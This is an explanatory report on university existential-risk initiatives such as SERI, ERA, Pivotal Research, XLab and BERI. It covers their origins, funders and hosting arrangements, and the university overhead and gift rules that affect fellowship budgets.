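# University existential-risk initiatives and the organizations that support them

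## What university existential-risk initiatives are and what they do

University existential-risk initiatives are small programmes, at or close to a university, that bring students and early-career researchers into the study of disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most offer a paid fellowship of two or three months, during which each participant does one research project. A few charities also support existing university research groups by handling their hiring, purchasing and contracts. The main one, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), dates from 2017. The best-known student programmes, at Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago and in Switzerland, began between 2020 and 2022.

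### The risks

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as horrible but "endurable" risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them. *Existential Risk* (2013) kept both extinction and lost potential in its definition, which is the version later writers usually cite.

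A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. In December 2022, the United States Congress wrote both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" into law. The statute, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction, and doesn't mention lost potential. Its definition of global catastrophic risk covers events grave enough to do significant harm to civilization. The statute also makes the Secretary of Homeland Security jointly responsible for an assessment of global catastrophic risk, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site.

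Student programmes mostly use "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" interchangeably. For example, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site where many of these programmes advertise, gives the initiative's purpose as reducing global catastrophic risks. The distinction hardly matters to a fellow, since a project on detecting new viruses in wastewater looks the same whether the feared pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it. It matters more to a funder, because a claim to have reduced the risk of extinction is much stronger than a claim to have reduced the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would recover.

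University existential-risk initiatives repeatedly cover four subjects: artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) announced all four as topics for its 2026 symposium. ERA, the Cambridge programme, listed the same four in July 2023, along with a "Misc & Meta" category. The argument for studying such risks together is that different catastrophes can have the same consequences. S. M. Amadae, who directs Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), says in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight) can all cause food shortages. A plan for feeding people without much sunlight would help after more than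 one of these disasters.

### The missing route into the field

Students who want to work on existential risk have far fewer degrees, supervisors and jobs to choose from than students in an established field such as chemistry. According to Physics Today, only a handful of centres study several of these risks together, and centres more commonly study just one. CSER opened in 2012 and did not start a master's degree until 2025. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, and the centre expects its first doctoral students in autumn 2027. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) teaches an undergraduate class, "Are we doomed?", and hopes to offer a degree eventually. At Stanford, one undergraduate major had a brand-new concentration in catastrophic risks when SERI launched, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global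 threats* (2020).

The programmes also say that supervisors are scarce. In its call for 2027 fellows, ERA writes that only a handful of mentors and organizations work on catastrophic risk from AI. XLab writes in its 2026 call, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, that few people understand both AI and nuclear security, and that the literature on AI safety is so shallow that a dedicated junior researcher can reach its frontier within months. Both are recruiting notices, so their claims deserve some skepticism. ERA lists more than a handful of organizations that supply its own mentors, including the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage is more plausible in the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons than in AI safety as a whole.

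Entry-level jobs are harder to count. CSER's first master's students were heading for finance, the civil service and think tanks, among other places, which suggests that few employers yet hire specifically for work on existential risk. Fellowships are also hard to get. Pivotal Research, the successor to the Swiss programme, accepts around 3% of applicants and says comparable programmes accept between 1% and 5%. Many people presumably apply to several, so the share who get in somewhere must be higher than those rates. Even so, most interested students can't enter the field this way. The few who are accepted gain a first piece of research and somebody who can vouch for it.

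Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a charity evaluation for donors, describes SERI as having two jobs, building an academic discipline and supplying it with experts. Each job depends on the other, because students need people in the field to teach them, and the field would die out without new students.

### Programmes for students and services for researchers

Student programmes recruit and train people to work on existential risk. In 2020, SERI's first plans were for a speaker series and $7,500 stipends for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects. ERA, Pivotal and XLab run small fellowships on broadly the same model. Pivotal reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts, XLab has had just over 100 summer students since 2022, and ERA expected to have had more than 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023.

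BERI instead serves researchers who already have university posts but have trouble getting things done there, such as hiring an assistant quickly or buying equipment. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many grants in this field, describes the help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. It puts its programme spending since 2017 at over $33 million.

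University initiatives and the organizations that support them often work on the same fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* records $400,000 that went to BERI, rather than to Stanford, for Stanford's summer fellows. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* shows two grants for XLab totaling $380,800, with $244,728 going to the university and $136,072 to BERI. Counting only the university's grant would omit more than a third of the fellowship's funding.

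| Organization | Founded | Renamed | Form in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | February 2017 | No | Charity serving university research groups and sponsored projects |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | May 2020 | No | Stanford faculty and student programme; symposium in 2026 |
| ERA | 2021, as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) | Existential Risk Alliance from December 2022, later just ERA | AI fellowship in Cambridge; next ten-week round from January 2027 |
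| Pivotal Research | 2021, as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) | 2024 | Nine-week AI and biodefence fellowships in London |
| XLab | First fellowship in 2022, as the Chicago School of Existential Risk | By 2024 | University of Chicago laboratory; ten-week summer fellowship |

The subjects changed along with the names. ERA still had "existential risk" in its full name when it announced its separation from CERI, but Pivotal Research dropped the phrase when it moved its fellowship to London. ERA's main fellowship now covers only AI, though it also planned one on AI and biosecurity for summer 2026. Pivotal Research covers AI and, through a separate fellowship launched in 2026, defence against pandemics. XLab's 2025 fellowship included pathogens and climate-induced migration, while its 2026 call was for work on AI, nuclear security or both. All three programmes have dropped climate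 change from their current calls, and only SERI still advertises all four subjects.

ERA says it made its choice because it thinks the next two or three years could be critical for reducing risks from the most advanced AI. Money may be another reason, since XLab's 2025 grants came from a funding call specifically for work on "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

### The working vocabulary

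A research fellowship at these initiatives is a paid, supervised project for a student or early-career researcher, usually lasting 6 to 12 weeks. It differs from a research assistantship, where a professor sets the question. XLab's fellows, for example, choose their own question, argue for its importance, pick the methods and submit a substantial piece of writing at the end.

Fellows receive either a stipend, which is a fixed sum to live on during training, or a wage, which is paid under an employment contract and carries the taxes and legal protections that come with one. XLab pays stipends, which the University of Chicago listed for 2025 as $7,500 with free campus housing and meals or $9,500 without them. The 2026 stipend was $10,000 with both. ERA's terms for early 2026 look more like a wage. *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a repost of the advertisement by Mansoura University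 in Egypt, lists a salary at a rate of £34,125 a year, or £5,250 for the eight weeks. However, ERA now promises its 2027 fellows a "competitive stipend". The advertised term doesn't establish a fellow's tax or visa position, so applicants who need to know it would need to see the contract.

In a doctorate, one supervisor usually both advises on the research and keeps the student on track. The fellowships divide this work between a mentor and a research manager. The mentor is a subject expert, often from another institution, who advises on the content of the project. The research manager is a member of the programme's staff who helps with scope, progress and career plans. At Pivotal, each fellow meets both every week. XLab assigns each fellow a research manager, but fellows find and approach their own mentors with some help from staff, which is harder for students who are shy or have few contacts.

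The host is the legal body that employs the staff, holds the money and is responsible for the programme if something goes wrong. It may not be the institution that the programme is publicly associated with. For example, a programme can be based in Cambridge and attended mostly by Cambridge students but have a host with no legal tie to the university.

Money reaches a host as a gift or a grant. A gift has few or no conditions, and the donor expects nothing in return. A grant has a stated purpose and often requires a budget and reports. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists both from BERI's first year: two unrestricted donations of $100,000, and a grant of $403,890 for BERI's core staff and its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A university may apply different rules and charges to gifts and grants.

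Overhead, also called indirect costs, is what a university charges on a grant to cover buildings, administration and other general expenses. At a rate of 20%, a project that needs $100,000 has to raise $120,000 if the university adds overhead on top. If the university instead takes overhead out of a $100,000 grant, the project has $80,000 to spend.

In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status. The sponsor can employ the project's staff, sign its contracts and accept tax-deductible donations for it. It does not supply the money, though new programmes sometimes expect it to. The Biodiversity Heritage Library (BHL), which uses a fiscal sponsor, stresses that it must still find its own funding.

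### Effective altruism and the funders

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Many of them have concluded that preventing global catastrophes is among the best ways to do this, partly because so many future lives depend on it. The movement's local groups were involved in several of the student programmes. SERI grew out of an alliance between three Stanford units and the effective altruism community there. CHERI started as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, and the Chicago School of Existential Risk advertised its fellowship on the website of the university's effective altruism group. The professors involved often came to this work by routes other than effective altruism. Stephen Luby, who cofounded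 SERI, is a public-health physician, and Daniel Holz, who founded XLab, is a physicist.

Four funders appear again and again:

- Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that directs money chiefly for Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.
- Jaan Tallinn is a cofounder of Skype and of CSER who gives both directly and through other bodies.
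- The Survival and Flourishing Fund passes applications to a changing group of independent assessors, who recommend grants to its donors; Granted AI, a grants directory that reposts the fund's own explanation, names Tallinn among those donors.
- The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations from many people and give them out as grants.

The field depends heavily on Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy had given SERI more than $1.5 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $60,000, so roughly nine-tenths of the listed money came from Open Philanthropy. BERI's funding was more mixed. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists about $17 million up to July 2022, including more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open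 Philanthropy. Another $1.6 million came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Tallinn's total share was probably higher. XLab also has support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks that Tallinn also cofounded.

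## Choosing a host: inside, beside or outside the university

Funders can give a student organizer money to get started, but a programme that employs people and brings fellows together every year needs a host. The choice of host affects who can take part, who pays the staff and how easily the programme can move or grow. SERI is inside a university, as part of Stanford. ERA works beside one, with mentors and partners at the University of Cambridge but its own board. CHERI, now Pivotal Research, grew out of a national effective altruism organization and works outside universities altogether. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains people for research on AI safety, started under SERI's name and had dropped it by 2023.

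### Inside: the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

SERI grew out of a class. Stephen Luby emailed Paul Edwards, whom Stanford had just hired, to ask if he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had worked on climate change for 30 years and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war. He told The Stanford Daily that he had never met Luby but said yes immediately. By its second year the course had about 100 students. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* records a December 2019 recommendation of $250,000 to support teaching students about global catastrophic risks. SERI launched on May 15, 2020. Its host within Stanford is the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies.

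Undergraduates had to find a mentor and write a proposal to apply for one of the first summer's $7,500 stipends. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the president of Stanford's student effective altruism group, helped design the programme. He said it received scores of detailed applications, with climate change the most common topic. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have taken millions of dollars. That sounds too high, since even 100 stipends would have cost $750,000, but SERI clearly had more applicants than it could fund. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.5 million over two years. Good Ventures says the grant was meant for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty.

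Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors soon after its first conference, in April 2021. Much of its case was that the hosts, CISAC and Stanford, gave a very young programme credibility, access to clever people and the ability to bring important people together. As evidence, it cited the conference speakers, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty. CISAC also had good links to government. Its previous co-director, Colin Kahl, had become the US undersecretary of defense for policy, and Condoleezza Rice began her career with a fellowship there. But CISAC had these links before SERI existed, and it is hard to tell how much they help a student on a summer stipend.

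Founders Pledge also expected other universities to copy Stanford, because administrators at prestigious universities watch what their peers fund. Initiatives with almost the same name did appear in Cambridge and Switzerland in 2021, and the Swiss one copied SERI's statement of purpose nearly word for word, as quoted in EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*. But a student founded the Cambridge initiative and an effective altruism organization launched the Swiss one, so neither depended on administrators following Stanford's example.

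Another hope was that a prestigious job at Stanford would make applied work more respectable. Founders Pledge quoted Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, as saying that doctoral students often put off applied questions because their disciplines don't consider such work intellectually demanding. CISAC was looking for about $100,000 a year to pay a postdoctoral fellow who would research existential risks and teach one or two undergraduate courses.

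Founders Pledge also warned that SERI had little track record, which made it a riskier grant than an established institute. It expected SERI's effects to be slow and diffuse, since an undergraduate who became interested through SERI might not be able to do anything about existential risk for many years, and SERI would be only one of many influences on that student's career. The recommendation largely repeated the opinion of SERI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, because Founders Pledge relied on its background research. Founders Pledge disclosed that it had also received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

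Edwards, SERI's co-director, had no tenured post at Stanford. Grants and gifts supported his work, and Founders Pledge told donors that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary. Luby, a professor in the medical school with several other senior appointments, presumably had more secure pay. A programme based at Stanford can therefore still need donors to keep its co-director employed. Founders who are offered a home in a university should ask who would pay each member of staff once the grant ends.

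In 2022 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) moved its summer fellowship off campus. *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) advertised ten paid weeks in Berkeley, across San Francisco Bay. The organizers mainly wanted undergraduate and graduate students, but anyone could apply. They could not help with visas, so people from abroad could only take part remotely. The fellowship kept the Stanford name but was no longer limited to Stanford students, and it apparently couldn't use the university's process for bringing foreigners into the country.

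The fellowship later went back to campus. In its 2025 call, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) described the program as "currently only open to Stanford students", and it kept that restriction in 2026. For summer 2026 it offered $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time research, only $500 more than the 2020 stipend and an increase well below inflation. Fellows had to be Stanford undergraduates or master's students who would still be enrolled the following year, and they had to work on campus, where SERI gave them space in Encina Hall. Each would meet weekly with a mentor, who could be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or an expert from industry.

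This rule excludes nearly everyone in the world, but it also makes the programme much easier to run. Foreign students at Stanford already have visas, and staff can advertise through the university and judge applicants whose courses and professors they know. Stanford is also large enough to supply candidates. The application site showed 164 active applications for 2026, though some may have been incomplete. A small college with the same rule might struggle to fill ten places.

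### How MATS began under SERI and left it

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS in the autumn of 2021 for people who wanted to do theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. That December, SERI described a six-week trial in which the researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Each participant finished by writing a clearer, longer version of an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post.

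Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, was one of those participants and told the story on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*. The organizers picked people from an online AI safety course run by effective altruists in Cambridge. After six weeks of part-time reading, five people did research projects of about two months. Kidd, who had just finished a physics doctorate in Australia and had led a university effective altruism group there, travelled to Berkeley and gave the organizers a list of suggestions based on how he had run his own group. They asked him to help with the next round. Oliver Zhang then left to cofound the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Victor Warlop left after one more programme. Christian Smith joined Kidd soon afterwards, and the two have run MATS since. MATS now lists Kidd and Smith as cofounders, although by Kidd's account Zhang and Warlop had started the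 programme before he or Smith helped to run it.

The second round still used Stanford's name. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Z, 2022) announced it as a SERI programme and gave a Stanford email address for prospective mentors and organizers. Participants would read part time for four weeks, try a project with a mentor for two and, if that went well, spend eight weeks in Berkeley. They could earn $22,000 in total, with housing and other expenses paid on top. People from abroad could come on a B1 business visitor visa.

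SERI's ordinary fellowship ran in the same city that summer but limited foreign applicants to remote work. The two programmes carried the same university's name, yet they differed on whether foreign participants could come in person. A founder therefore shouldn't assume that a famous host can bring people into the country, and should find out who will handle the visas and on what legal basis.

MATS had few ties to Stanford when it left. Its money, office and most of its mentors were already outside the university, and the people who had tied it to SERI went elsewhere. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first round and $1,008,127 for the second, both to BERI. For the fourth round, in summer 2023, it recommended $1,240,840 to another charity, AI Safety Support, and still described MATS as SERI's programme. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, written after that summer, Rocket, Gil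 and colleagues described the programme as "formerly SERI MATS". Kidd doesn't describe a dispute with Stanford or a day on which the programme became independent.

MATS had also outgrown any programme for one university's students. It had 60 participants in summer 2023, up from five. Only 30% were students, and 13% had finished a doctorate. Almost none of them could have applied under SERI's current rules.

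Because MATS was independent, it had to build things that a university already has. Kidd gives two main reasons why it survived when many projects from 2022 did not. First, he and Smith insisted on having a human resources department and a policy on participants' welfare, which he says some similar projects saw as needless restrictions. Second, they worked hard to understand how their main funder made decisions, so that they could choose mentors it would want to support. A group that stays inside a university gets human resources and a welfare policy from its host, but it still has to understand its funder.

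### Beside: from CERI to ERA

Nandini Shiralkar, an engineering student at Trinity College, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021. CERI soon had several projects. Students ran some of them alone, such as an introductory course, and ran others with full-time organizers, such as the summer fellowship. In December 2022 the organizers separated the projects. CERI went back to being a university student group, and ERA, a new nonprofit project, took over the fellowship.

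ERA gave mostly practical reasons for the new name. CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI already existed, and the team spent too much time explaining which was which. A different name might reach different applicants, and it would let the organizers run a fellowship in another city. One reader replied that they would have kept "Cambridge" for its prestige, which effective altruists tend to underrate. ERA accepted that it was giving something up but thought the advantages were larger.

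ERA gave up very little. Its 2023 round was still called the "ERA Cambridge Fellowship", and the current one is the "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship". Cambridge is also a city, so a programme there can use the name without belonging to the university. An organization that left Stanford would find this harder, because most people take "Stanford" to mean only the university. Applications to ERA also held up. A commenter put the 2022 figures at 650 applicants for 24 places, and Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) reports more than 600 for 31 places in 2023. But because the fellowship kept "Cambridge" in its name, these figures can't show how many people would have applied without it.

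In 2023, before it became a charity, ERA was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organization that also handles administration for other groups (Nandini Shiralkar, 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*). Rethink Priorities' staff did much of the operational work. The money came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, which recommended £661,720 for that year's fellowship. Trinity's article presents the programme as a student's achievement, says she secured the Open Philanthropy funding, and doesn't mention any money from the college.

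ERA now appears to be a charity in its own right. In June 2026, it advertised on CharityJob for a director of operations to prepare board papers, ensure compliance with charity law and manage ERA's own licence to sponsor visas. The site lists ERA as a registered charity. The change is probably recent, because ERA still called itself a "nonprofit project" in a 2025 advertisement. ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy* treats ERA as an employer and refers to its "charitable activities", but gives neither a charity number nor the name of a registered company. A donor, or a fellow about to sign a contract, should ask for the charity number and look it up in the official register.

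ERA collaborates with parts of the university, but these collaborations don't make it a university body. In 2024 ERA said it was working with CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (which studies AI) and the Krueger AI Safety Lab in the engineering department. ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* lists the Leverhulme Centre and a group at Oxford as partners in a 2025 event. ERA's current home page lists the University of Cambridge among the places its mentors come from. The university's data science centre, C2D3, advertised ERA's summer 2026 fellowship in a notice titled *ERA*.

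ERA's fellows work in its own space in the centre of Cambridge, although its 2025 job advertisement described an eight-week fellowship "at the University of Cambridge". Applicants who need a formal university affiliation, for instance to use a library, may want to check whether the fellowship includes one.

ERA's staff have disagreed about the benefits of being in Cambridge. When ERA narrowed its fellowship to AI in 2024, it argued that Cambridge had exceptional people in that field and that its office shared a building with other AI safety projects. Two former research managers doubted this. Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows, pointed out that the research centres had been there for years, so they couldn't explain a change in 2024. The other, who had managed the climate fellows, thought that Cambridge's main advantage was the contact between people working on different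 risks, especially through CSER, and that London might be a better place for AI governance. If the second manager is right, a founder should look at what a university's researchers work on before giving much weight to its name.

Because ERA is separate from the university, it has been able to take almost anyone. Applicants need only be 18 by the first day, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the winter 2027 round, ERA will take about 30 to 35 people, pay them £10,000 each for ten weeks and sponsor their visas. ERA has also been able to grow quickly, from one fellowship a year in 2025 to at least five programmes a year, according to its *Careers* page. Its current staff page lists 16 research managers and 11 people who run the programmes.

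Housing is a weakness of this arrangement. In 2024 fellows lived together at Emmanuel College during July and August. The winter 2027 fellowship runs from January 18 to March 26, when Cambridge students need most of the college rooms. ERA now tells applicants in its FAQ that it does not provide accommodation and has set the stipend with rent in mind, though it still promises on its home page to cover lodging. A programme beside a university can often use the university's rooms and people when they are free, but the university's students come first.

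### Outside: from CHERI to Pivotal Research

When CHERI started in 2021, it had a parent organization, Effective Altruism Switzerland, but no host university. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it an early grant despite concerns that the programme had never run before and that its organizer still needed to find more advisers, mainly mentors for the students. The fund was also unsure how many promising students there were at Swiss universities who would not go to a competing summer programme such as SERI's.

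The shortage of Swiss students was a serious worry because CHERI had planned to accept only students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad. More people from other countries wanted to come that summer than the organizers had expected, and CHERI solved the problem by opening the programme to at least the rest of Europe. By 2024 the organizers also no longer saw access to mentors as a large concern, because they expected most meetings between fellows and mentors to happen online wherever the fellowship was.

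In 2023, its last summer in Geneva, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative tried to take advantage of its location. It offered an eight-week in-person fellowship and said it was especially interested in governance projects because it had close connections with policy organizations. A year later, it had a new name and held its fellowship in London.

Pivotal Research said it dropped the Swiss name because it no longer worked only in Switzerland. It moved the fellowship, though not the whole organization, to London mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. The organizers had learned from earlier rounds that a fellowship alone is a poor way to create a new centre for a field, because it lasts only one season and little keeps the fellows in the city afterwards. In London, the fellows would work in the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, alongside BlueDot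 Impact, which runs courses; Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI systems; and the later stage of the MATS programme. Kidd and Smith of MATS had helped to found that office.

A reader named Oscar argued that the move would make the fellowship less different from ERA and MATS, since London already had other projects, and would leave continental Europe with fewer opportunities. Pivotal's organizers largely agreed and said they were considering future projects away from the established centres, but they still thought fellows would gain more from being around people in the field. Kidd holds a similar view. He told Haimes that people can spend about three months in a place like London or the San Francisco Bay Area, meet the right people, and go home with much of the benefit of living there. Kidd and Pivotal both run programmes in such places, so they have a reason to favour them, but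 Pivotal had also tried running its fellowship elsewhere for three summers.

The organization changed its leadership as well as its location. Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's director, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, its programme director, and Tilman Räuker, a former research manager at ERA, became co-directors. Räuker, who posts on the forum as Tilman, has advertised there for research managers at Pivotal. The nine-week 2024 fellowship was open to anyone and paid £5,000. It also provided two meals a day on weekdays and help with travel and housing.

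Because CHERI had no university, it was free to move. CISAC could hardly move SERI from Stanford to Chicago just because more people there cared about nuclear war. But CHERI also lacked a name like Stanford's to attract applicants or impress a ministry, so it had to build its reputation through its mentors and former fellows. One reader noticed that its new name, Pivotal, was already used by a contest in the field.

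### How a founder could choose

The main differences are in the table. The figures for pay come from different years, and housing costs make them hard to compare.

| | Inside: SERI | Beside: ERA | Outside: Pivotal Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | Stanford, partly with donors' money | ERA; in 2023 it was a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities | Pivotal; it began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland |
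| Who may take part | Continuing Stanford undergraduates and master's students | Anyone aged 18 or over | Anyone |
| Pay for fellows | $8,000 for 10 weeks (2026) | £10,000 for 10 weeks (2027) | £5,000 for 9 weeks, with help for housing (2024) |
| What a university brings | Credibility, campus space, applicants and well-known speakers | Some mentors, partners and a famous place name | Nothing directly |
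| Main cost | Closed to outsiders; cannot easily move | Must run its own administration; no claim on university rooms | Must earn a reputation without a university's help |

An inside host suits a founder who mainly wants to reach one university's students and has a senior professor willing to put time into the programme. Without such a professor, the university probably wouldn't take the programme on. SERI existed only because two senior professors were already teaching a popular class. An inside programme can still admit people from other places. In 2024 ERA told people interested in risks other than AI to consider the University of Chicago's summer fellowship, which suggests that the fellowship was not limited to Chicago students. A founder should therefore ask a possible host whether outsiders can apply.

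If the programme needs people from many countries, the host's ability to sponsor visas matters more than a famous name. ERA has its own licence to do this. A new group won't, but a fiscal sponsor can help. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* offers to help a project's staff apply for American or British work visas, and by the end of 2025 it had completed 32 successful applications. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship but supported only 15 projects.

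Rethink Priorities' fees for new projects usually start at 14%. If it charged that on the whole of a grant the size of ERA's in 2023, the fee would be about £93,000. In 2026, ERA advertised for a director of operations at a salary of £80,000 to £100,000. So for a programme of that size, a sponsor costs roughly as much as one senior administrator, and a small new organization would need more than one person to do everything a sponsor does. Independence makes more financial sense for a group with several programmes, as ERA now has, because its fixed costs don't rise with every extra grant as a percentage fee does.

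The choice between beside and outside the university depends mostly on whom the fellows need to meet. If those people work at a particular university, it is worth being within walking distance of it, even with no formal tie. If they work at companies, charities and government bodies, a shared office in a city such as London may be more useful than a college. Pivotal's experience suggests that online mentors can make up for a shortage of local experts, but not for missed lunch conversations or a lack of local jobs afterwards.

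Founders can also change hosts. ERA, MATS and CHERI started under an existing name or organization and became more independent once they had their own staff and funders. This route looks sensible, but these three programmes survived, and Kidd recalls that many others started around 2022 and disappeared. Some of those may have begun in the same way.

Anyone who takes this route should agree at the start on who keeps what if the programme leaves. In Cambridge, the student group kept the name CERI, while ERA took the fellowship and its staff. MATS kept its name but dropped the Stanford initiative's name from the front. Both separations seem to have gone smoothly, and it probably helped that neither programme depended on its university for money.

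## University rules that slow the work

A programme inside a university has to follow the university's rules, including those on money, hiring and purchasing. ERA and Pivotal Research avoid many of these rules by running their own administration, although tax, employment and immigration law still apply to them. Most of the rules exist for good reasons, but a delay of a few weeks that hardly matters to a five-year laboratory project can ruin a ten-week fellowship.

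### Accepting the money

Before a university can spend outside money, it has to decide whether the money is a gift or funding for a sponsored project. Stanford's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) allows a donor to restrict a gift to one purpose and still receive progress reports. For a sponsored project, Stanford and the funder sign an agreement that includes a statement of work and usually requires a detailed budget, regular financial reports and the return of unspent money.

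Donors sometimes write "grant" when they mean a gift, or the reverse, so the funder's wording isn't enough to classify the money. If Stanford's staff can't tell which it is, the research office decides, and somebody may have to ask the donor. Each round of questions adds time before the programme can spend anything.

Stanford charges no overhead on fellowship money for students the funder has already named, because it treats that money as student aid. If Stanford chooses the fellows and the money is for research training, it treats the money as a training grant, a kind of sponsored project. A programme like SERI's needs to choose its own fellows, so its funding might not count as student aid, the cheaper category. An ordinary gift to the programme could avoid the problem, as long as the donor doesn't ask for anything that would turn it into a contract.

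Universities check what a funder expects in return for an award. A donor who gets something valuable back may not be entitled to a full tax deduction. A funder who expects to own the data or approve the results could compromise the research, and the university needs to find that out before a student starts work. Sending the same award back and forth between two offices adds no protection, and a founder can reduce it by asking the funder for a clear letter at the start. Stanford's template for simple gifts from companies and foundations states that Stanford keeps the intellectual property or data.

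The gift letter should describe the purpose broadly, because Stanford refuses gifts that it can't use as the donor intends and needs the donor's approval to change the purpose later. A gift "for summer research on climate catastrophe" would have been awkward for any of the programmes that have since narrowed their work to AI.

### What overhead takes

American universities negotiate their overhead rates with the federal government. For research on campus, Stanford's *Rates* (2021), updated in August 2025, lists 54.0% for the 2026 fiscal year. UC Berkeley's rate is 60.5%, the last figure in the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). According to the University of California's *Background on Rate Agreements*, the university also applies these rates to private sponsors, so they affect even a programme with no government money.

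Stanford applies its 54% rate to a project's direct costs, such as salaries and travel, rather than to the whole award. If a $100,000 award has to cover both the direct costs and Stanford's charge, the project gets $100,000 divided by 1.54, or $64,935, and Stanford gets the other $35,065. At a negotiated rate of 15%, the project would get $86,957.

In the table, overhead is assumed to apply to every direct cost. The last column shows the total a funder would pay, including overhead, for the project to receive a full $100,000.

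| Charge | Left for the project from $100,000 | Total price of a $100,000 project |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate of 15% | $86,957 | $115,000 |
| Stanford research rate, 54.0% | $64,935 | $154,000 |
| UC Berkeley research rate, 60.5% | $62,305 | $160,500 |
| Stanford charge on gifts, 8% | $92,593 | $108,000 |
| UC Berkeley fee on research gifts, 10.5% | $89,500 | $111,732 |

UC Berkeley deducts its gift fee from the whole gift, unlike the other four charges. Some private funders also define overhead as a share of the whole award, so a 15% rate would leave $85,000 of a $100,000 award. The difference between the two methods is about $2,000 at 15% but almost $19,000 at 54%, so a founder should get the method in writing as well as the rate.

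Real projects often keep more than the table suggests. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates & Recovery* (2026) explains that universities apply the federal rate to only some direct costs. Federal rules generally exclude costs such as equipment, tuition and fellowship stipends. If $40,000 of the award went on stipends that carried no overhead, the project would keep about $79,000 at Stanford's rate. A fellowship programme that spends most of its money on stipends therefore has good reason to check how the university will classify them.

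The rate can also depend on where the research is done. Stanford's off-campus rate is 28.8%, a little over half its on-campus rate, because off-campus projects use fewer of its buildings.

Universities also charge fees on gifts, though much lower ones. Stanford takes its 8% when the programme spends the money, according to its *Infrastructure Charges* policy. A donor who won't pay can ask the department to cover the charge from another source. If the provost and the chief financial officer refuse to allow that, Stanford must turn the gift down. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, last revised in 2021) gives 7.5 points of the 10.5% fee to the unit that administers the gift, 2 to central research offices and 1 to future research. The fee on gifts that aren't for research is 5%.

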